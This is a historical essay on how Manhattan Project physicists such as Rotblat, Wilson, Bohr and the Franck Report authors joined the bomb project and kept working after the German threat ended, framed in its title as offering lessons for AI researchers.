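# Manhattan Project scientists and their absorption into the nuclear weapons establishment: the history and its lessons for AI researchers

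## Why physicists joined the atomic bomb project

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian partners, built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it under General Leslie Groves, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many of the project's leading physicists, a good number of them refugees from fascism, joined because they feared Germany would build such a bomb first. Germany never came close, and it surrendered three months before Hiroshima, but almost all of these physicists kept working. Over the next two decades, some campaigned over who should control atomic energy, some advised the government, and some designed weapons hundreds of times more powerful than the first bombs. People who work on other powerful technologies now study the episode. In *Lessons from the Development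 of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) treats it as a reference case for fields such as artificial intelligence, but warns that the new technologies are not weapons and that no world war is driving them.

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits into two roughly equal parts, gives off energy and releases more neutrons, usually two. If each fission causes more than one further fission on average, the number of fissions grows exponentially in a chain reaction. This requires a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller lump. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes an enormous industrial effort. The alternative is plutonium, which a reactor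 makes from the common uranium-238 and which chemists can then extract. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of heavy hydrogen, and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of theorists at Berkeley reported in 1942, early in the project, that fusion explosions might be possible, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010).

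### The argument from Germany

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's discovery of fission in Berlin in December 1938 alarmed physicists who had fled Hitler. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because he saw its military use. In the summer of 1939 he helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt.

Einstein (1939) was cautious in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*. He called a chain reaction almost certain in the near future but a bomb "much less certain". He wrote that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, but that it might prove too heavy for an aircraft. He also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium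 research. Neither fact showed that Germany had a bomb project. Einstein asked for a go-between with the physicists, attention to the supply of uranium ore, and money to speed up experiments, but he did not ask for an American bomb project.

Roosevelt set up a committee, which made its first grant, of $6,000, in February 1940. A month later, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, made a fuller argument for a bomb in a short paper for the British government. Its non-technical half sets out the reasoning that many later recruits gave as their own.

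In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated that about a pound of separated uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy the centre of a big city. They wrote that no structure could withstand the blast. Radiation would kill anyone who entered the area for days afterwards, and the wind could carry it to people several miles away. Because the radiation from almost any attack would kill large numbers of civilians, they thought the bomb might be "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They expected heavy civilian losses even from a depth charge used near a naval base.

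Up to that point, Frisch and Peierls's argument favoured leaving the bomb alone, but the possibility of a German bomb led them to the opposite conclusion. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the idea. But the theoretical data were all published, so Britain could not assume that nobody there had, and they believed a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice, which would make a German project hard to detect. No shelter would protect a population from such a bomb, and they thought the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating the uranium would take several months at best, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. They therefore urged Britain to begin production at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb.

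Given what anyone knew in 1940, the argument for building a bomb to deter a German one is hard to fault. The Dartmouth mathematician John Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, believes with hindsight that the Allies would have done better not to build the weapon, but he cannot see how a well-informed physicist could have justified that choice in 1940 or 1941. However, the argument gives no reason to continue the project if Germany turns out to have nothing to deter, or to bomb a country that has no atomic weapons. And because it requires only that nobody can rule out a German bomb, only good intelligence could defeat it.

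Frisch and Peierls badly underestimated the critical mass. A British committee that followed up their work, code-named MAUD, put it at ten kilograms, about twenty times their figure, and the American separation plants grew into some of the largest industrial works of the war. A German effort on the necessary scale would have been much harder to hide than Frisch and Peierls supposed.

The MAUD report reached Washington in July 1941 and got the American programme moving, which Einstein's letter had failed to do. Ord describes the programme up to then as stuck in a badly run committee, whose head had filed the British findings away without showing them to his scientists. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed Roosevelt's wartime science office, took the case to the President in October. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and committed $500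 million in December 1942. The MAUD report had by then given the Americans a further motive, because it suggested that a bomb might arrive soon enough to affect the outcome of the war.

### An Army construction project

Groves took command in September 1942, under a Military Policy Committee. According to a declassified wartime report in the National Security Archive, the committee had general charge of making atomic bombs and planning "their use as a weapon". Bush was a member, with the chemist James Conant, president of Harvard, as his alternate; the other members were officers. No physicist working on the bomb belonged to it. The President and a Top Policy Group set broad policy. The group consisted of Bush, Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's Chief of Staff, George Marshall. Gosling writes that when the Army arrived, the scientists moved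 into a supporting role in a construction enterprise.

Most of the Manhattan Project's spending went to producing uranium and plutonium for the bombs. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium, received 63 percent, and Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium, received 21 percent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Oppenheimer's staff designed and assembled the bombs, received 4 percent. University laboratories did much of the early research. The most important for this report is the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, where Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction on December 2, 1942.

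Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in the summer of 1944. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at 20 percent a month, and those who resigned cited illness, other jobs or bad working conditions. Hardly any of them could have quit because they objected to the project's purpose, since they did not know it.

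Under Groves's rule of compartmentalization, each worker was to learn only what his or her own task required. Los Alamos was a partial exception. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how Oppenheimer set up a weekly colloquium for the scientific staff over Groves's complaints, and how Groves still forbade talk of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites. Censors read the residents' mail, and the security office controlled their travel. The same account records an early success for the scientists. Groves had planned to put them in uniform as officers of a military laboratory, but he backed down when many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected, because he needed them and they had not yet signed on.

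### What the Allies knew of the German programme

Many of the physicists believed that Germany might be two years ahead. But according to *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Germans had concluded by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never organized their research into an industrial programme. Historians still argue about why. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist in the German work, later suggested moral reluctance, while Groves blamed scientific error. Wellerstein thinks the industrial gap matters more than what Heisenberg understood, which is persuasive given how much of the American money went into industrial plants.

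Evidence that the German nuclear effort was small reached the Allies slowly and unevenly. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, reports that by the summer of 1942 the British knew from a source inside the Norwegian heavy-water plant that it was shipping to only two German addresses, one of them an academic institute. Heavy water is used in reactors, and these destinations suggested small experiments. That inference was correct, though two addresses are thin evidence. The British did not pass the information on to the Americans. The physicist Nina Byers writes in *Fermi and Szilard* (2002) that by the winter of 1943 to 1944 intelligence sources were reporting no sign of a German bomb project, and Szilard and others had begun to worry more about what would follow the war.

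Groves wanted firmer proof. Ordinary military intelligence could not help, because secrecy had kept its officers from learning enough about atomic energy to recognize evidence of it. In late 1943 the Army therefore formed a special unit, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies and question scientists. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) traces its progress. Two physicists in Italy guessed that Germany would need at least a decade to build a bomb. In Paris in August 1944, Frédéric Joliot-Curie told the team that the Germans had made little progress. In November 1944, papers captured at Strasbourg convinced the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that there was no German bomb. Groves did not report that the danger was definitely over until April 1945, when his men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt.

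Lamperti notes that the scientists at Los Alamos did not receive the Alsos findings, though the conclusion became generally understood there. The fear of a German bomb was therefore reasonable at the start but mistaken by 1943, and officials in Washington knew it was unfounded some months before the physicists could be sure.

The project's leaders had never tied the bomb to the fear of a German one as closely as the scientists had. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the minutes of a Military Policy Committee meeting in May 1943, eighteen months before documents found in Strasbourg showed that Germany had no bomb. The members discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a concentration of Japanese ships, partly because the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. When Goudsmit remarked to an officer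 on Groves's staff that the Allies would now not have to use their bomb, the officer replied that if they had it, they would use it. In March 1945 Groves recorded that he and the Under Secretary of War had agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". He added that flinching now would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work.

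### Those who declined

A few physicists refused to join. Lise Meitner, who with her nephew Frisch had given the first physical explanation of fission, was living in Sweden as a refugee from the Nazis. When the British invited her to join their team in 1943, she said she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Fermi in Rome before moving to Quebec, turned down a place in the Anglo-Canadian project in Montreal because he thought no good could come of more monstrous means of destruction. He later spent much of his time on fossils and botany. Both had experienced fascism firsthand, so a lenient view of Hitler does not explain their refusals.

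Isidor Rabi had more mixed reasons for refusing to join. He was associate director of the laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developed radar, and Oppenheimer offered him the same post at Los Alamos. According to Lamperti, Rabi answered that he was serious about the war and that "we could lose it with insufficient radar". His wife also did not want to move. And he had hated bombing since seeing photographs of a Japanese raid near Shanghai, because a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust". He was not consistent about this, since his radar helped aircraft bomb German cities, he visited Los Alamos as a consultant, and he accepted the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a way to end the war quickly. But he judged correctly that radar was essential to winning the war and the bomb was not. He also already had urgent war work, so refusing was easier for him than for a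 nuclear physicist whose whole field had moved to New Mexico.

### Absorption, co-optation and two look-alikes

In this report, absorption means continuing to work for, depend on or argue within the weapons establishment after one's original reason for joining is gone. The weapons establishment consists of the laboratories, agencies, military offices and advisory committees that built nuclear weapons and set policy on them. Describing someone as absorbed is not a judgment of them, because a person may lose one good reason and find another.

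Co-optation is one possible explanation of how scientists were absorbed into the nuclear weapons establishment. The classic account is the American sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of how a federal power and development agency dealt with local interests in the Tennessee Valley. Selznick defined co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure" of an organization to avert threats to its stability or existence. He distinguished informal co-optation, in which the organization gives up some real power to people strong enough to demand it, from formal co-optation, in which it shares public responsibility for decisions but keeps the power to make them. A scientist on an advisory committee might be in either position, whatever his title.

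A physicist who objects to a weapon, joins a committee and then comes to support the weapon may have been persuaded by a better argument or a new fact, though from outside this can look the same as being absorbed by the institution. One test is whether the same argument would have persuaded someone who knew as much but had no post to lose. Another is whether the physicist reconsiders when the original reason no longer holds. Someone persuaded by the danger from Germany should at least have reconsidered when that danger ended.

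Selection can make an organization's members seem to have grown loyal even though nobody's mind has changed, because the organization takes in people who already agree with it or keeps out those who do not. Meitner and Rasetti chose to stay out of the Manhattan Project, so two of the profession's firmest objectors were never at Los Alamos. Army security officers shut four of Oppenheimer's students out of the project over their politics, although Oppenheimer and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence had wanted at least some of them. Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to start the work, never received clearance to go to Los Alamos, and Groves had agents follow him throughout the war.

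## Los Alamos after the German threat ended: one scientist leaves and the others stay

As far as historians know, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb. He sailed for home on Christmas Eve 1944. Early in 1945, Robert Wilson, the American who led Rotblat's old cyclotron group, called a meeting to ask why the laboratory was still building a bomb when Germany had nearly lost the war. Those who came agreed to finish the bomb.

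### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat had worked out the argument for a deterrent by himself. In early 1939, in Warsaw, he found that fission released neutrons and saw that a bomb might be possible, but put the idea aside. That spring he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and there he began to fear that Germany would build one. He described what followed to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). In August he went back to Poland to fetch his wife, Tola. While there, he asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with his rough calculations and would not advise him, but said he would not do such work himself. Rotblat returned to Britain just before the war began. Tola was too ill to travel with him and did not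 survive the war. Once Germany had overrun Poland, he took a proposal for bomb research to Chadwick. He had spent months deciding that only the need to deter a German bomb could justify the work, so he knew he would have no reason to continue if Germany was not building one.

Chadwick later led the Manhattan Project's British mission, which was open only to British subjects. Rotblat refused British citizenship because he meant to go home to Poland, and Groves made an exception for him at Chadwick's request. At Los Alamos, Rotblat lodged at first with the Chadwicks, and Groves often came to dinner. According to *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article by Rotblat, Groves said at one of these dinners in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, whose pact with Hitler had opened the way to the invasion of Poland. But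 thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and the remark seemed to him a betrayal of an ally. He was too stunned to reply, and Chadwick said nothing either.

Rotblat also talked with Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had fled the German occupation in 1943 and now advised the laboratory. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West. Until then, Rotblat had thought only about Germany.

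Rotblat's fear of Germany was weakening too. The Americans were putting enormous resources into the bomb and still did not have one, so he doubted that Germany could build one in the middle of a war. He stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. In October 1944, Chadwick told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and he decided to leave.

Sherwin questioned the October date because the Alsos mission did not capture its decisive papers until November. Rotblat insisted on it, and he may well have been right. Other intelligence had supported the same conclusion for months, and Chadwick had shared secret reports with him before. Chadwick had once asked him to calculate whether Germany could poison London with radioactive material, and Rotblat found that it could not. Either way, Rotblat had news that most of his colleagues lacked, so they were not responding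 to the same facts when they stayed at the end of 1944. By the spring of 1945, though, anyone could see that Germany was beaten.

Chadwick did not share Rotblat's politics and warned him that leaving would cause trouble with the Americans. He nevertheless took the request to Peer de Silva, the Army's intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who had to approve it. De Silva produced a thick dossier. His agents had followed Rotblat for months and concluded that he planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. The dossier was right that Rotblat had been meeting a young woman in Santa Fe. He said that he was helping her through some distress and that Chadwick knew of every visit, but the visits broke the security rules. Rotblat soon discredited the rest of the dossier, because the agents had given dates and places for the supposed conversations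 and he could show that he had been elsewhere.

De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless, but he ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. In a letter published in The New York Review of Books in 2005, a man who had corresponded with Rotblat wrote that security officials had threatened to arrest Rotblat if he did. Rotblat agreed with Chadwick to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, which was partly true. His colleagues gave him a farewell party. A box holding all his research notes and letters disappeared between Washington and New York on his way home, and he never recovered it. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Joseph Rotblat* records that the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964.

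Someone who resigns can affect a project by taking away skills it needs or by giving colleagues a reason to reconsider. Rotblat's departure cleared his conscience but had no visible effect on the bomb. He was one experimenter among hundreds, and his colleagues believed he had gone home because of his wife.

### The reasons others gave for staying

Rotblat could not discuss his decision to leave with colleagues once he had announced it, so his account of their motives rests on earlier conversations and on much later ones. The reason for staying he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the theory was correct, and thought debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save many American lives, and they put off their concerns until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have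 stopped when the German threat ended, but feared that acting alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

Rotblat's judgment of the majority is the least reliable part of this list. He was writing forty years later as the man who had left, and other scientists may have had scruples that they did not voice in a wartime laboratory. Rotblat himself repeated Groves's remark to one colleague at most.

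The attraction of the physics is better documented. Wilson, in *A Reluctant Division Leader*, recalls shouting "No!" when Oppenheimer asked him in 1944 to head the laboratory's new Research Division. He gave in when Enrico Fermi offered to meet him every Friday to discuss the division's physics, a chance for which he was ready "to sell my soul". Richard Feynman, another young physicist at Los Alamos, fits none of Rotblat's groups, because by his own account he had stopped considering whether to stay. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers 2002), he told the BBC late in life that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

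After Germany was beaten, a physicist could sincerely hold a new reason for the work, the hope of saving American lives. Waiting for the test only postponed the decision and left very little time for it, because the attack on Hiroshima came three weeks after the test on July 16, 1945.

When Sherwin asked why he had acted differently from the rest, Rotblat answered that any large group will have someone at the end of the spectrum. He added that he had begun bomb research in Britain on his own initiative, before he knew anyone else was doing it, and so felt more responsible than those who had been recruited. Lizka, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that he had thought the matter through before he joined and was less caught up in the social life of Los Alamos. Leaving was also easier for him in practical terms because he answered to Chadwick rather than Oppenheimer and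 had a laboratory in Liverpool to go back to.

### Doubts about the story

Rotblat first told this story publicly in 1985, when an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him to write it down. He warned readers that he had left out personal matters that were not unimportant. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports a talk that year in which Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, discussed these matters and argued that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves did not want foreign scientists carrying bomb secrets around the world after the war. French scientists in the Canadian branch of the project wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist, and the Americans and British quarrelled over this. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing all non-British members from his mission, and Rotblat was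 still a Polish citizen.

The French quarrel is unlikely to be the main reason Rotblat left. Wellerstein places it in December 1944, the month Rotblat sailed, but by Rotblat's account he had asked to leave soon after Chadwick's visit in October, and Chadwick had been reluctant. No other witness confirms that sequence, though, and the quarrel may help explain why the authorities let him go. Chadwick also had plans for Rotblat at home. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) quotes Chadwick on the "very obvious advantages" for British physics of having Rotblat back in Liverpool. Brown now describes the departure as "far more complicated" than the 1985 account, "but no less noble".

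Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, raised a different doubt in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Groves's appointment book shows that Rotblat called on him in Washington on February 25, 1944, and that Groves visited Los Alamos twice in March. The dinner could have happened when Rotblat said it did, most likely at the end of the month. But Rotblat stayed another eight months, and Norris asked how much the remark had really influenced his decision to leave. Rotblat had already told his correspondent in *The New York Review of Books* that Groves had shocked him, but that the news about Germany made him leave.

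What Groves said is less certain. In 1985 Rotblat reported that Groves had called defeating the Soviets "the real purpose" of the bomb, but admitted that he might not have the exact words. Four years later he told Sherwin that Groves had called it "one purpose". The second version is much milder, because an officer could expect the bomb to be useful against the Soviet Union and still be building it to win the current war. Nobody else recorded the remark. Brown and Wellerstein both find it plausible, though Wellerstein thinks it slightly "too perfect".

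The eight months are also evidence of how hard it was to stop. The possibility of a German bomb had been enough for Rotblat to begin work in 1939. He thought one unlikely from his first weeks at Los Alamos in 1944, yet he kept working until someone told him that there was none.

### Bohr and the younger scientists

Bohr had tried and failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to open early talks with the Soviet Union, and at Los Alamos he spoke constantly about the world after the war. In 1982 Wilson called him almost the conscience of the project. But in an essay that Lizka quotes, Wilson remembered sitting on the floor among "awestruck listeners" while Bohr agonized over the future, and finding much of the talk playful. Wilson did not fully understand what they were making until he saw it explode. Rotblat remembered evening discussions of politics among twenty or twenty-five people, sometimes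 including Bohr or Oppenheimer. They talked about dividing Germany and about the Far East, but mostly avoided the bomb.

Oppenheimer described Bohr's influence in a 1964 lecture at Los Alamos, the text of which is edited in Meade (2023), *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He said Bohr's first serious question on arriving was whether the bomb was really big enough. Bohr expected the bomb to change how far the world could tolerate war, and hoped the shared danger would bring nations to cooperate. Oppenheimer said that for many at the laboratory, Bohr "made the enterprise, which often looked so macabre, seem hopeful", and admitted that they had very much wanted to believe it.

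Bohr's teaching could therefore support either leaving or staying. His warning about an arms race added to Rotblat's reasons for leaving, while his hope that the bomb might do some good made it easier for Oppenheimer to continue. But that hope depended on governments talking to one another before the bomb existed, and the scientists at Los Alamos could not make those talks happen by working harder.

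### The meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget"

Wilson had been a pacifist before the war. While Oppenheimer was organizing the laboratory, Wilson asked him why the Russians were not taking part, and Oppenheimer changed the subject. Early in 1945 Wilson posted notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", using the laboratory's word for the bomb. The title made fun of the solemn lectures he had heard at Princeton on the impact of one thing on another.

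Wilson described the meeting in 1982, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the Army's security officers and suggested that he drop the idea. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About twenty people, including the physicist Victor Weisskopf, gathered in the cyclotron building and asked why they were still making a bomb. Oppenheimer dominated the discussion.

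By then Wilson could place the meeting only between January and April 1945, and his memory of who argued what may be just as imprecise. But *Co-operation or Chaos?*, an article he wrote within months of the war's end, supports the outline of his account. In it, he recalled that scientists at Los Alamos had begun to organize before the test, first a handful, then fifty, and eventually about 500.

The scientists at the meeting were persuaded by an argument about the United Nations, which delegates were to gather in San Francisco on April 25 to found. If the Americans could build a bomb, so could others, and an organization designed without knowledge of the bomb might be unable to keep the peace. The scientists also suspected that the Army would try to keep the weapon secret after the war unless it had been dramatically demonstrated. They concluded that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate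 it, so that the people designing the peace would know what it could do.

The scientists were right that other countries could build a bomb, as the Soviet test of 1949 proved. Their fear of Army secrecy came largely from their own quarrels with security officers. They had more reason for it than they knew, because Roosevelt and Churchill had privately agreed in September 1944 to keep the project in the highest secrecy. But the programme had cost nearly $2 billion, and its leaders would have found it hard to hide the result from Congress for long after the war.

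The argument also assumed that governments could not take the bomb into account until they had seen one explode, but the United States could have told its allies what it expected to have. That was close to what Bohr wanted. In a memorandum of March 1945, which Oppenheimer read out in his lecture, Bohr warned that an approach made after preparations were far advanced might look like "an attempt at coercion". Wilson's colleagues shared Bohr's concern for the postwar order, but they wanted the bomb to come before the talks between governments, not after.

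The schedule was another problem. According to Oppenheimer's lecture, the laboratory knew by March 1945 when the bombs would be ready, because the dates depended almost entirely on the production of uranium and plutonium. The test took place on July 16, nearly three weeks after delegates signed the United Nations Charter on June 26. Its founders had therefore worked without knowing about the bomb, as the meeting had feared. By the end of June, anyone who had stayed only to prevent this had reason to reconsider, but Wilson does not mention anyone who did.

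Even if every step had been sound, the argument would have justified only a demonstration. The aim was to let governments know that the bomb existed and worked, and an explosion in a desert before foreign observers could have shown them that. Destroying a city would also have shown them, but it would have killed tens of thousands of people, so it needed a further justification, such as forcing Japan to surrender or the belief that an explosion in empty country would convince nobody. Wilson favoured a demonstration, and thought he might have picked up the idea in Chicago, where he went about once a month as a courier to the Met Lab.

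The scientists at the meeting agreed to finish the bomb so that someone could demonstrate it, but none of them had the power to decide whether it would be set off in a desert or dropped on a city. Wilson does not recall them asking anyone in Washington to promise a demonstration. Once the bomb was finished, the decision belonged to officials who had been discussing Japanese targets since 1943.

Wilson later called the meeting's conclusion a "rationalization". It is hard to tell whether Oppenheimer believed it. He may well have been sincere, since it resembles the hope he said he had taken from Bohr, but it also kept Wilson and his staff at work when the laboratory badly needed them. In March 1945, at about the time of the meeting, Oppenheimer gave Wilson's division of some forty physicists the job of measuring the nuclear effects of the first test, and Wilson wrote that they "pitched in with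 gusto".

### What the two men did afterwards

Wilson described the test as an epiphany. He had known for years that the bomb was possible, but he wrote that only seeing it made him grasp that everyone at Los Alamos shared the responsibility Bohr had been preaching about. He then considered the project over. In 1946 he wrote that he and his colleagues had not worked for four years to give the United States nuclear energy "as a great club". He returned to his pacifist views and would take no part in secret projects. *Robert Wilson (1914–2000)*, a short biography on the Atomic Archive website, adds that he refused any work that required a security clearance. Oppenheimer, who had stayed on as a government adviser, thought this was the wrong response. The two men quarrelled whenever they met, and made peace only after the government revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954.

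After his refusal, Wilson became a leading builder of particle accelerators and the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory for high-energy physics. Rotblat also had a long career, but he suffered more for his choices. For some years he still taught nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme. After Hiroshima he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and move into medical physics, and in 1950 he took up a chair at a London medical college. Brown reports that Chadwick, trying to keep him in nuclear physics, warned him that the move would prevent his election to the Royal Society. The Society did not elect him until 1995, when he was 86. Both men were gifted enough to find good posts elsewhere, so their careers are weak evidence of the risks for a less prominent colleague who was afraid to leave.

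Rotblat left the project in 1944, but he wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would refuse to work on a bomb if a similar situation arose.

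## The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel's answer, June 1945

The scientists at Wilson's meeting wanted to finish the bomb first and let governments discuss it afterwards. Bohr had spent much of 1944 urging Roosevelt and Churchill to begin those discussions before the bomb was finished, without success. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago tried again to influence the government, with a paper for the Secretary of War. The Franck Report opposed a surprise attack on Japan. Five days later the Scientific Panel, four better-known scientists whom the government had chosen as advisers, gave the opposite advice.

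### Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt and Churchill

Bohr expected other industrial countries to be able to build the bomb before long, and did not expect the alliance with the Soviet Union to outlast the war. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to speak privately to Stalin before the bomb was finished, because a later approach might look like coercion. In a July 1944 memorandum, parts of which he published in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security".

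Oppenheimer told the story of Bohr's campaign in lectures that The New York Review of Books printed in shortened form. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British uranium work, supported Bohr. Felix Frankfurter, a justice of the US Supreme Court, took the idea to Roosevelt early in 1944, and Roosevelt sent an encouraging message to London through Bohr. But when Bohr met Churchill, Churchill bickered with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr could hardly talk. Bohr then put Roosevelt's message in a letter to Churchill, but Oppenheimer knew of no reply. Bohr met Roosevelt in late August and came away very hopeful.

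In September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), they rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb, and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Bohr had proposed telling only Stalin. Other officials misunderstood him even more badly. On September 22, Bush wrote in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that Bohr seemed to want immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany and a peace that Britain and America would keep by controlling the bomb themselves.

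Several officials shared Bohr's fears. Hymans finds in *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) that senior British officials tried during 1944 to raise the bomb's use and its postwar control with Washington, but Churchill rebuffed them. According to Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), Bush and Conant warned Stimson in September 1944 of a global arms race and told him that international inspection was needed. On April 25, 1945, Stimson told the new President, Harry Truman, that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly in time (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945).

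Stalin might well have refused. Bohr's plan depended on an open world, in which no country could hide a threat to the others, and Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr knew how foreign this idea was to the Soviet government. But asking Stalin privately would have risked little, because Soviet agents, some of them inside Los Alamos, were already reporting on the project, and he would have learned almost nothing new.

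### The Interim Committee decides

Roosevelt died on April 12. Bush gave Bohr's memoranda to Stimson, who in May set up the Interim Committee to advise him and Truman on atomic energy. Its eight members included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton and James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Four project leaders advised the Committee as its Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Karl's brother Arthur Compton, who headed the work in Chicago.

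The Panel joined the Committee for its meeting on May 31. Over lunch, according to Gosling, Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might convince Japan to surrender. The others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a later attack would lose its shock value. Oppenheimer said in the 1960s that nobody at the formal session had discussed using the bomb, but the meeting notes contradict him. In a passage Burr quotes, they describe the best target as "a vital war plant employing a large number of workers", with workers' houses close around it. Oppenheimer was also involved in choosing targets. The Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists, had met in his office at Los Alamos on May 10 (Target Committee, 1945).

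On June 1 Byrnes recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. The Committee agreed and wanted no prior warning given. Byers reports that historians believe Truman saw Byrnes later that day and made the decision then. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Burr cites, thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb. On either view, the matter was nearly settled when the scientists in Chicago started writing.

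### The argument of the Franck Report

Arthur Compton told senior staff at the Met Lab about the Committee on June 2. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he reported the Committee's conclusions about using the bomb, but Byers thinks he left them out. If she is right, his staff may have believed the question was still open. Compton agreed to let them send their views to Washington, and a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, finished its report on June 11. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist, drafted it. Franck's committee also included Szilard; Glenn Seaborg, a discoverer of plutonium who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission; and J. C. Stearns, probably the "Dr. Stearns" who had sat with the Target Committee a month earlier.

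*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began with ways the United States might try to protect itself without an agreement. It argued that secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most, because the basic facts of fission were common knowledge and Soviet physicists, who had understood their implications by 1940, could retrace the American work in that time. Nor could the United States rely on cornering the supply of uranium. Czechoslovakia had old deposits outside Western control, and the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land, so no one could be sure it lacked large reserves.

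Franck and his colleagues argued that a larger arsenal would not make the country safe either. A rival who feared losing a long race would have a reason to strike early, especially if he distrusted American intentions. He could hide bombs in major cities and explode them all at once. They calculated that ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy at least 500 square miles, and that an attacker could easily pick a hundred American districts of five square miles each whose loss would cripple the nation. The only other protection they could think of was to scatter the country's industry and population, and they admitted how hard that would be.

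The Franck Report called for an international agreement on nuclear weapons, backed by real inspection. International agents could ration uranium ore at the mines, or allow unlimited production and track every pound. The report argued that other countries also dreaded nuclear war, so only a lack of trust stood in the way of an agreement. It warned that if the United States built the bomb in secret and then used it on Japan without warning, it would find it hard to persuade other countries that it wanted such weapons abolished.

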